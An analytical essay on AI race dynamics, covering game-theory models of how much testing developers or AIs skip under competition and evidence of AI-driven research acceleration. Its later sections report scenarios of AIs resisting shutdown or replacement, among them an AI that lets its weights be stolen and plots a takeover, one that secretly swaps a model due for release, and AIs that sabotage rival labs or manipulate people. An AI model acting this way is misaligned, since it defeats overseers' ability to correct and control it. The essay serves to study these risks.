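*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The race can become safer when the state that is behind catches up, if enmity is high and that state already had a decent chance of winning with what it had. It was gambling on a version it barely understood, and after catching up it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state that is hopelessly far behind doesn't gamble at all.

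In the same model, making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity between two states, if each use of the most powerful version carries more than a 20% risk of disaster, the states can settle into an equilibrium where neither uses it until one has fully mastered it. If safety research brings that risk below about 17%, both use it at every stage. Similarly, a new safety feature could make the battery companies confident enough to skip their trials. Once the states are using the most powerful version anyway, any further safety improvement makes disaster less likely.

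### More rivals

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that teams copy whichever strategy has been paying off instead of calculating the best one. Unsafe teams work s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything. (Here s is speed, not safety.) If the race is short and the final prize dwarfs any income along the way, two thresholds matter:

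- Teams do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p > 1 − 1/s.
- Safe behaviour tends to spread only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The second threshold is higher because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, teams tend to end up unsafe even though all would do better if all were safe. Han and colleagues find that regulation would do harm below 33%, because everyone gains from the extra speed. But they count only the teams' own payoffs, so this doesn't hold if a setback also hurts people outside the race.

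With more than two teams, the range in which teams are unsafe against their own interests widens, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. In very long races, income along the way matters more than the final prize, so teams usually end up behaving safely. Han and colleagues find that in some of these races teams are too cautious for their own good.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms make the race more dangerous. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms moves some of it towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They do so because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well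 try to win. Because the hazard is shared, a firm's decision to stay in the race doesn't show that it thinks the race is worth running.

The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend part of them on safety, but with many firms they make it more dangerous.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race and estimates the risk of catastrophe. Laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and going slower leaves more time for safety research. The risk is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between the three risks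 are more informative than their levels.

The rise occurs because each laboratory counts a smaller share of the danger its own speed adds, and because there are more competitors to take the prize from. Gan assumes that the total danger at any given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds its own danger, laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

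In most of these models, more rivals mean more risk. The exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model occurs only when skill decides the race and teams are unsure of each other's skill. This exception seems a weak reason to welcome more competitors.

### When safety helps, and when the loser gets something

All these models assume that safety slows a team down or takes resources away from speed, but often it does neither. For example, a battery-designing agent that misjudges which compounds catch fire is both dangerous and bad at designing batteries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, points out that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on a better product. It predicts that fierce competition will encourage a lot of safety work for many types of accident, but reports signs that companies neglect catastrophic risks.

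If safety up to a level of 0.4 made a team faster in Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team would choose less than 0.4, and the risk of disaster could never exceed 60%. The race would still push teams to cut safety above that level. This includes precautions that customers don't notice and that don't improve the product, such as checking whether a capable new model has changed its goals.

The models also tend to assume a large prize for coming first. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line short of conquest, and that a leader who speeds up often helps competitors catch up because knowledge leaks. If the battery company that came second still got half of V, the two companies would settle at 21 days of testing and a 2.4% risk, instead of 11.5 days and 6.4%. But developers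 act on what they believe about the prize. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests treating them as rational actors who think that winning the race to AGI means deciding humanity's fate.

Competitors could also share the prize on purpose. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to Armstrong and colleagues' model a promise by every team to give away part of its winnings. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has an effect like reducing enmity. Suppose two teams with public capabilities, μ = 2 and e = 1, pledge half the prize to causes they value 60% as much as keeping the money. The risk of disaster falls from 42% to 28%, and each team's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40 despite the donation. The winner would have to keep the promise, though, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it might by then be powerful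 enough to obstruct the courts.

Gan finds that if arriving early mattered half as much for winning the prize, the risk with three laboratories would fall from 75% to 49%. If every laboratory published its findings on capabilities immediately, none could get ahead. The period would then last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk would be about 6%. In practice, laboratories would publish late and keep some of their research private, which would bring back part of the race.

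## Why delay costs more when each upgrade speeds up the next

Suppose the upgrade that the battery company is testing can design better upgrades as well as better batteries. A delay then holds back every later version too, and a rival that has finished testing may already be using its own upgrade to build the next one.

### How far a delay leaves an agent behind

If capability doubles every m months, an agent that stands still for T months falls behind an otherwise identical rival by a factor of

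2^(T/m)

A one-month delay leaves the rival 6% ahead if capability doubles every year, but twice as capable if capability doubles every month. If the two divided a prize in proportion to their capabilities, the delay would cut the agent's share from 50% to about 49% in the slow case and to 33% in the fast one.

The gap can also grow without any further delay. Suppose the agent loses a month while capability is doubling once a year, and never pauses again. It stays one month behind, but if it and its rival both later reach a rate of doubling every month, the rival will be twice as capable. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, makes the same point about the gap between the models that AI companies use themselves and those they release. As progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of weeks means a larger difference in ability.

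An agent that tests every upgrade loses time with each one. Suppose each upgrade doubles capability, and the agent tests each one for a month while its rival tests none. If an upgrade takes six months to build, the rival is about 22% more capable after a year. If it takes one month, the agent completes six doublings in the year and the rival completes twelve, which makes the rival 64 times as capable.

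These figures are worst cases, because the old version can continue the research during a trial. If the new version would work 20% faster, the old one does in a 30-day trial what the new one would have done in 25 days, so the trial delays the research by five days. If the new version would work twice as fast, the delay is 15 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find the same effect in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. They assume developers must wait before using each new AI model for AI research. A 60-day wait for every model delays superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are this short because research continues during each wait with a model that is only slightly worse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the industry,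 and Anthropic has committed itself to 14.

A developer that waited 126 days would fall behind only if its rivals didn't wait too, but progress would be very fast during that time. If capability were doubling every month by then, the rivals' capability would grow by a factor of about 18 in 126 days, or 2.3 in 37 days.

### Small risks over many upgrades

Testing less also becomes more dangerous when there are many upgrades. If each of 20 upgrades has a 2% chance of a defect when the agent adopts it, the chance that at least one has a defect is

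1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

If each of 20 upgrades carries an independent 0.5% risk, the total risk is 9.5%. An agent that wants to keep the total below 10% can therefore accept only about 0.5% per upgrade, even if 2% would seem reasonable for any single one.

At the battery company's detection rate of 0.1 a day, cutting the remaining defect probability from 2% to 0.5% takes about 14 more days of trials for each upgrade, or 277 days over 20 upgrades. If the trials ran ten times as fast, the total would be 28 days.

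The calculation assumes that the defects are independent, which they may not be. If a single blind spot caused them all, either every upgrade would have the defect or none would, and the chance of at least one would stay at 2%. But upgrades can pass defects on. The third version will help design and test the fourth, and if it has an unwanted goal, it has no reason to remove that goal from its successor. A defect like that makes later defects more likely and harder to find. Patel worries, for example, about rogue agents poisoning the training data of later models and leaving backdoors in the isolated environments meant to contain them.

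An agent testing a newer version can sometimes find an old defect, which gives it a second chance if the defect is a lost ability.

### Whether testing speeds up as fast as building

Better agents may also be better testers. In the one-agent model, the accepted risk depends on the ratio of the rival's arrival rate λ to the detection rate δ, so it doesn't change if both rise tenfold. With D = 0 and a 100-day rival, the battery company tested for 24 days and accepted a 1.8% risk. If the rival and the trials both become ten times as fast, the company tests for 2.4 days and still accepts 1.8%. An observer who saw only the shorter testing time might wrongly conclude that the company had become reckless.

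The result is very different if only the rival speeds up. Suppose that being preempted is as bad as adopting a defect (D = L) and δ stays at 0.1 a day:

| Rival | Arrival rate (λ) | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100-day | 0.01 a day | 9% |
| 40-day | 0.025 a day | 20% |
| 20-day | 0.05 a day | 33% |
| 10-day | 0.1 a day | 50% |

If q is below the figure in the last column, the risk is simply q.

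Real testing probably falls in between, since some trials speed up easily and others hardly at all. Automated trials made up of many short, separate uses are the easiest to speed up. If the developer can spare the chips from its research, 3,000 copies of the new version can do 3,000 trial uses at once.

A fault that appears only after a month of continuous work is harder to find quickly, because 30 copies working for a day each never reach the point where it occurs. A faster agent may get through a month's work in three days, but not if the work involves waiting for people or for a battery to age. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists long tasks, memory and large groups of agents as sources of problems that are hard to trigger in a short test. It proposes a minimum number of days of testing before a developer uses a new model internally,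 starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90 as models become more capable.

Human judgement is slow too, and developers may come to need more of it. Automated tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do research by itself had reached that point by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Surveying more staff would be easy, but they would still need time to work with a model before they could judge it.

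The model can be changed so that only some trials speed up. Let D = L = 4 and q = 20%, and suppose that three quarters of the defect probability comes from defects that automated trials can find, while the rest comes from defects that take calendar time to find, through slow trials. With both detection rates at 0.1 a day and a 100-day rival, the company tests for 7.9 days and accepts a 9.1% risk. If the rival and the automated trials become ten times as fast and the slow trials don't change, the company tests for about 14 hours and accepts a 12.9% risk. The risk from slow defects doubles, from 2.3 to 4.7 percentage points, because the slow trials find very few of them in 14 hours.

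A developer can avoid some of this delay by starting tests early. Under annawang's proposal, it would take snapshots of a model throughout training and run slow tests on them while training continued. This works only if the snapshot is similar enough to the version the developer adopts. For example, a snapshot taken before the last week of training won't contain a defect introduced during that week.

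### How strong the feedback is

How much of this applies to real developers depends on how much each upgrade speeds up the next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought, ask what would happen if AI did all the research and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Each improvement to the software would then let it do the work of more researchers and improve itself further. But the easy improvements come first, so each new one takes more effort than the last.

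The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Let r be the number of times the software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If research effort rises in proportion to the quality of the software, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 1 the pace is steady. At r = 2, a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by one of 8.5 months and one of six. At r = 0.5, the next two take 24 months and 48.

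Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Between 2012 and 2017, for example, the computing power needed to run image recognition at a given standard fell by a factor of 18. They conclude that r is probably above one, and that the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months. The main weakness of this estimate is that researchers made those past improvements with a growing supply of chips, so the data may overstate what extra effort achieves when the supply is fixed. Eth and Davidson also see obstacles in the limit on how many experiments can run at once and in training runs that take months. They think both can be overcome, because better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments and training need in the past.

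METR staff gathered more direct evidence inside Anthropic, where they spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not surprise METR. If the rate has doubled, a month's delay now leaves a competitor as far behind Anthropic as two months' delay did then.

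The estimate rests partly on AECI, a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which is a different explanation from AI doing the research.

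Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers go faster. The doubling seems more likely than not, but it concerns one company and tasks with clear answers.

A rival that watches only public releases would also misjudge Anthropic's position. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, calculates from METR's chart that the best model available to most Anthropic employees was on average about five AECI points ahead of the best public one between late February and late September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule out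 that reading. So a developer estimating λ from its rivals' releases would probably set it too low, unless it corrected for the models they keep back.

### Why delay may still be cheap

If progress runs into diminishing returns (r below one), each doubling takes longer than the last, so a given lead or delay matters less over time. A one-month lead is a 6% advantage in capability when capability doubles every year, and a 3% advantage when doubling takes two years.

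The acceleration at Anthropic itself gives some support to this view. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) There are three steps:

- Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and AI is speeding up only the algorithms. Algorithmic progress must therefore be two to three times as fast.
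- Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But Brinsa (2026) observes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that researchers who can prepare an experiment within hours may still have to wait for a model to finish training.

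If Cotra is roughly right, a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace of progress, and a single upgrade adds much less. A new version that made researchers 20% more productive would speed up algorithmic progress by about 10%. A 30-day trial would then lose less than three days of that progress, rather than the five days in the simpler calculation above.

Cotra nevertheless concludes from the same figures that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The constraints on progress are real, but the pace has so far kept rising despite them.

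Between countries, computing power may matter more than a few months of research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments, so Parrack thinks the United States could slow down with little or no loss of overall speed. The argument would weaken if China pooled its chips and American companies couldn't, or if export controls failed.

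Slowing the leader also slows those who learn from it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and may steal algorithms. If the American models are worse, there is less to copy. So when a leader spends an extra month testing, a follower that copies from it gains less than a month.

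None of this protects two American developers from each other if they have similar amounts of compute and do most of their own research. Outsiders know little about how far one leads the other, because each keeps its best models internal for a time. Nor does it let a developer delay for very long without losing ground to rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from superintelligence very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. A few more weeks of trials would lose less ground, particularly while the old version can keep working and an upgrade still takes months to build.

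## Whether AIs racing other AIs would skip their own checks

So far, people have decided when to stop testing, even where AI did much of the work. It's not obvious whether AIs would cut testing short if they made that decision themselves while competing against other AIs. Caspar Oesterheld thinks they would take large risks with their own goals to win. Peter Salib thinks most of them would rather not improve themselves at all.

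### Why a race rewards risky changes

*Self-improvement races* (Oesterheld, 2016), a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, argues that many changes an AI cannot show to be safe will still probably work. An AI that accepts some risk therefore has more changes to choose from and can improve faster. Improving faster gives it an advantage in a head-to-head contest, so each AI has a reason to accept the risk. If they all do, the result will almost certainly be something none of them wanted.

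Suppose the battery-designing agent has found 100 changes to itself, each of which would make it 1% faster, and can verify 20 of them. Those 20 would make it 22% faster, while all 100 would make it 2.7 times as fast. But if each unverified change has an independent 1% chance of altering its goals, the chance that at least one of the other 80 does is 55%. The temptation to skip verification depends on how many useful changes are hard to verify. If the agent could verify 95 of the changes, a reckless rival that made all 100 would end up only 5% faster.

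Oesterheld uses Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, to argue that verification is hard in general. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, such as by pursuing a particular goal, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it behaves that way. Many individual programs are still easy to check, and Oesterheld acknowledges that an AI could limit itself to changes it can prove correct. It would then have fewer changes available and would improve more slowly.

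The theorem matters less for neural networks, because nobody can currently prove much about their goals. For these systems, the choice is usually between a short trial and a long one, but the argument about speed still applies.

An AI can also limit the risk without a proof. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes a system that can add new code at any time but gives it a low reliability rating at first, so that the code has little influence until experience supports it. This suits a program made of many small parts. It's harder with a neural network, because one round of retraining can change everything at once, although an AI could start its successor on minor jobs. Gathering experience also takes time, so a rival that trusted its new code immediately would still be faster.

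### How much an AI would mind losing

Oesterheld suspects that AIs would race harder than groups of people do. Two hostile countries still want many of the same things, and each might prefer the other's victory to a takeover by an uncontrolled AI. An AI with human values that faces an AI with very strange ones has less reason for that preference. (In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the enmity between them is close to 1.)

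We can estimate the size of this effect with the battery company's numbers. Suppose an AI faces a 100-day rival. If it considers losing half as bad as adopting a defective upgrade (D = 2), it should test for 13 days and accept a 5.5% risk. If it considers the two equally bad (D = 4), it should test for 7.9 days and accept a 9.1% risk.

I'm not aware of a good reason to assume that competing AIs will have such different goals, though.

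Laboratories train their models on much the same text and for much the same work, so the models may turn out fairly alike. Even AIs with different goals don't always conflict. In AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two AIs with alien goals care little about Earth. They leave it to a third AI, which serves the United States, and the three divide the rest of the universe among themselves.

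Oesterheld allows that AIs may be better than people at communicating and negotiating compromises. In the scenario, the AIs reach a compromise, but they need a new AI to enforce it, and they aren't entirely confident that they have given it the right goals. AIs could therefore have to build a risky successor even under a deal meant to avoid one.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Salib applies to AIs the usual reasons that people have to fear a more capable AI. Whether an AI would act on those reasons depends on the order in which it gains three abilities:

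- improving itself
- recognising that an improved version might have different goals
- making an improved version share its goals, which Salib calls alignment

Salib expects AIs to recognize the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and then solve alignment. To improve itself on purpose, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system would pursue goals more effectively. That understanding is nearly enough to see the danger, but self-improvement also requires advanced machine-learning research. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that also has the right goals. The order of difficulty is the same for people. Most can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

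If this order is right, AIs will reach roughly human ability, see that they can't trust a successor, and choose not to build one. Salib therefore predicts a plateau near human level, at least if the choice is theirs. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did.

If alignment came before self-improvement, an AI could improve itself without pausing, which sounds much more dangerous. But Salib points out that alignment would then have to be easier than improving AI, and since people can already improve AI, they would probably solve alignment soon too.

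Readers of a shorter version of the paper objected that many improvements hardly threaten an AI's goals. For example, an AI could run on better chips, learn more about the world, build narrow tools, or make copies of itself that it deletes after each job. Salib agreed that some improvements are safer but thought these were less likely to transform what an AI can do. Even an exact copy could be a problem if the AI wants to maximise the amount of metal it personally bends, because the copy would want to bend the metal instead.

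This exchange seems to weaken the prediction of a plateau more than it weakens the basic argument. An AI could refuse to train a successor from scratch and still improve a lot through safer changes, particularly if it can make thousands of copies of itself. A commenter on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* thinks that an AI as good as a top human researcher would find many ways to become more capable while keeping its character. This would be slower than careless improvement, but the commenter guesses that a lead of a few months would be enough to stay ahead.

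### Gans's model of an AI that controls itself

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses an economic model to reach a conclusion like Salib's. In the model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has, and an AI that wants to make paper clips starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power.

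An AI that specialised in gaining power would soon be stronger than the paper-clip AI and would spend every resource on gaining more power. The paper-clip AI would end up making no paper clips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI wouldn't switch on a power-seeking AI either, because it too would lose its resources.

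Gans doubts that the paper-clip AI could tell the specialist to hand over its gains and then stop. The specialist could never be certain that it had enough power to finish its job, so it would keep accumulating more. But Gans concedes that this result depends on the improved AI being a separate agent. If an AI could rewrite itself and bind its future self to its original goals, it would have no reason to hold back. Salib considers the assumptions about specialists and unsolved alignment highly debatable, and offers an argument that doesn't need a separate specialist.

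Gans's model also has no rival AI. The paper-clip AI refuses to switch on a power-seeking specialist because refusing leaves it with some paper clips instead of none. If a rival AI were about to switch on its own specialist, refusing would leave the paper-clip AI with none, so even a tiny chance of controlling its own specialist would be a reason to try.

### When the rival might go ahead anyway

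A simple calculation shows where Salib's conclusion gives way to Oesterheld's. Suppose that an AI has an upgrade that it can't usefully test, because it can't read its successor's goals. It can adopt the upgrade now and win, or hold back for good. If it holds back, there is a probability p that its rival goes ahead and wins. Adopting is the better choice if the defect probability q is below

(V + pD)/(V + L)

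With V = 1 and L = 4 as before, the highest acceptable defect probabilities are:

| Loss from the rival's victory (D) | Rival will hold back (p = 0) | Even odds (p = 0.5) | Rival will go ahead (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 100% |

If losing the race only means missing out on the gain, an AI should refuse a very risky upgrade whatever its rival does, as Salib expects. If losing is as bad as adopting a defective upgrade and the rival is certain to go ahead, any upgrade with some chance of being sound is worth adopting, as Oesterheld fears. So the disagreement depends mostly on how bad losing is, how likely the rival is to hold back, and how dangerous an untested upgrade is.

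Salib suggests in a note that AI development may be a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter does best to stay at their post if the others stay, but to leave if the others leave. The bottom row of the table fits this description if q is 50%. The AI should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival going ahead is below 37.5%. If q is only 10%, it should go ahead even if it knows that its rival won't. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain when upgrades are very dangerous than when they are moderately dangerous.

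Why would an AI trust its rival to hold back? Salib suggests that AIs could show each other their code. But Salib's own argument relies on a neural network's goals being very hard to read, and a footnote admits that this might stand in the way. An AI that could read a rival's intentions from its parameters could probably also check its own successor, and would then have much less to fear from improving itself. (Checking whether a rival is training a new model may be easier than reading its intentions.)

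Salib also suggests that an AI could predict a rival that is an exact copy of itself. That could help copies of one model cooperate. But the most important rivals are likely to come from different laboratories, and even copies stop being identical once they learn different things.

The third suggestion, that very few AIs may be able to improve themselves, is more persuasive, at least early on. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one rival and 40% with ten. In the example above, a 40% chance is enough to make the AI go ahead as well.

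People would also keep building new AIs. Salib imagines that existing AIs might stop these developers by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. This might prevent a dangerous race, but the laboratories would already have lost control of their models.

Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, hopes that AIs will coordinate where people have failed to. One commenter replied that an AI could excuse itself just as people do, by saying that another company's AI would go ahead anyway. It would also be under pressure to believe that its alignment methods work, because that belief would make it easier to get on with research. Another commenter answered that people rush partly because they doubt the danger is real, and that if it is real, more capable AIs should doubt it less.

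The same discussion mentions a tabletop exercise in which the players acting as misaligned AIs refused to build superintelligences because they didn't expect to control them. In another game, an American AI refused to work on making AI more capable until people it trusted were in charge, but was willing to sabotage China's progress. These games show that people who imagine themselves in an AI's position can arrive at Salib's reasoning, but they are weak evidence of what an AI would do.

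### An AI that expects to be replaced

An AI may also be in a hurry because its own laboratory is about to replace it. Manheim argues that today's models are building their replacements rather than improving themselves, and that a company discards each model as the company advances. An AI that follows Salib's advice and refuses to improve itself still faces replacement, because people can build the next model without it.

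How much such an AI would hurry depends on whether it knows when it will be replaced. Suppose it has an upgrade that would let it prevent its replacement, with the battery company's figures of q = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 a day. If it knows that the laboratory will replace it in exactly 30 days, it can test almost until then and reduce the defect risk to 1%. If the replacement could come on any day, with an average wait of 30 days, it is in the same position as an agent with a 30-day rival. If it considers replacement as bad as a defect (D = 4), it should then skip the trials and accept the full 20% risk. If replacement only means missing the gain (D = 0), it should test for about 14 days and accept a 5% risk.

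Not knowing when a deadline will fall can cause more haste than the deadline itself. Laboratories shouldn't necessarily announce the date, though, because that would also give a model planning to resist more time to prepare.

In the AI Futures Project scenario, an AI called Agent-4 expects its company to discover its real goals and shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It later joins another AI in trying to provoke a conflict that would help them take over. They put their chance of success at only 10%, but they act early because an American AI will overtake them if they wait.

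An AI in this position need not modify itself, but caution about self-improvement evidently doesn't imply caution about anything else. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, recounts a story about an AI called Sable. Sable finds that further training would change its goals and that it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It then secretly replaces a smaller model that its developer is about to release with one it designed.

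Expecting to be replaced can also make an AI want to slow research down. A commenter on Manheim's post imagines an AI that manipulates people into delaying research so that it has time to work out how to align its own successor.

Making replacement less bad for the AI could reduce the pressure. Buck (2025), in *Linkpost*, proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal their misalignment and cooperate. An AI that could probably take over would refuse, but one too weak to do so may have no better option. In the example above, a payment that lowered D from 4 to 0 would lengthen the trials from nothing to two weeks, and might persuade the AI not to resist at all. But the AI would have to believe that people would pay, possibly after they had stopped running it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore favours deals that people can verifiably complete soon.

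### Models that don't make the decision

Current models fit neither picture well, because laboratories choose upgrades for them. It isn't clear that the models care how they are changed. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, guesses that AIs probably don't yet have real preferences about how they should change, and that their own reports about this are not very informative.

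Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI might fear a stronger one. Much more capable models now write most of Anthropic's code, and so help to build their replacements. Progress has sped up rather than levelled off. This shows that a model can understand the argument and carry on with the work, though it doesn't refute a prediction about what AIs would do if they had a say.

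Researchers have started to ask models about such choices directly. One test question in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lets a model choose to give its successor its own values while making the successor appear to follow the official specification. Answers to written questions are limited evidence of what a model would do if it controlled a real training run. The paper also finds that what a model reads about AI during training affects how aligned it is, so a model's attitude to its successor may depend as much on its training as on any calculation about rivals.

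Manheim expects that if a model refused to work on its successor, its company could punish the refusal or keep trying until it got a model that agreed. A company in a close race has the most reason to do this. Its models might then help rush out upgrades without having weighed the risks of the race for themselves.

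## When rivals can slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks and ask what makes such an agreement so hard to reach.

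The remarks are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do. But they describe a problem of assurance rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because someone who would stop if everyone else did mainly needs to be sure that the others will stop. Rivals can face this kind of problem when a disaster would end everyone's profits.

### How far the race goes

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same speed. Each can stop at any time but can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, disaster strikes at a rate h that depends on how advanced the leading firm is. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. If both stop before a disaster, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

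Say that one firm has stopped and the other is wondering whether to go on for another month. If that month would raise all its later profits by 3% and brings a 2% chance of disaster, it should go on. If the chance of disaster is 4%, it should stop. In general, it should stop once

proportional gain in profit from going further ≤ h

The discount rate doesn't appear, because the gain and the danger both apply to the same future profits.

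This condition also limits how far two active firms will go. At the first point where it holds for two equally advanced firms, if one stops, the other sees this and prefers to stop too. Each firm knows it can end the race by stopping there, so neither goes any further. That point is the upper bound. The lower bound is the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the proportional gain from going further, so a firm with an active rival goes at least that far.

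The upper bound is the point where a firm would stop if it always believed its rival was just about to stop. Before that point, the firm overestimates the benefit of continuing, because its rival actually keeps pace.

One of their examples shows how costly this can be. If we measure time in years, the disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year, and a firm with a one-year lead gets 73% of the market. The following figures come from their formulas:

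| Where both firms stop | Years of development | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Best point for the two together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.5 | 78% |

Even though both firms are rational and see each other's every move, there is an equilibrium in which both go to the upper bound. Each then expects to earn 31% less than at the best joint stopping point, and 27% less than if neither had started.

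A higher disaster rate shortens the race in this model, but only because stopping ends the danger. If the technology stays dangerous once it exists, the firm faces the existing danger whether it stops or not, so only the increase from further development matters. It should then stop once the proportional gain from further development is no more than h′/(r + h), where h is the disaster rate, h′ is how fast h rises with further development, and r is the discount rate. A constant danger, however severe, can't stop the race. Adding the same amount of danger at every stage makes the race longer, because the firms have less left to lose. A company that already uses a model it doesn't trust is probably closer to the case where the danger continues after stopping.

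### Slow news and doubts about the rival

If a firm doesn't learn at once that its rival has stopped, the first to stop risks falling behind in the meantime, and disaster can still strike. When news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When news is fast enough, both stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop second. On average, they overshoot the upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in the news.

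In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at 25% a year. The disaster rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. Each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did. With a 10% discount rate, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. AI companies would surely notice a rival's pause sooner than that, so slow news doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to slowing down together.

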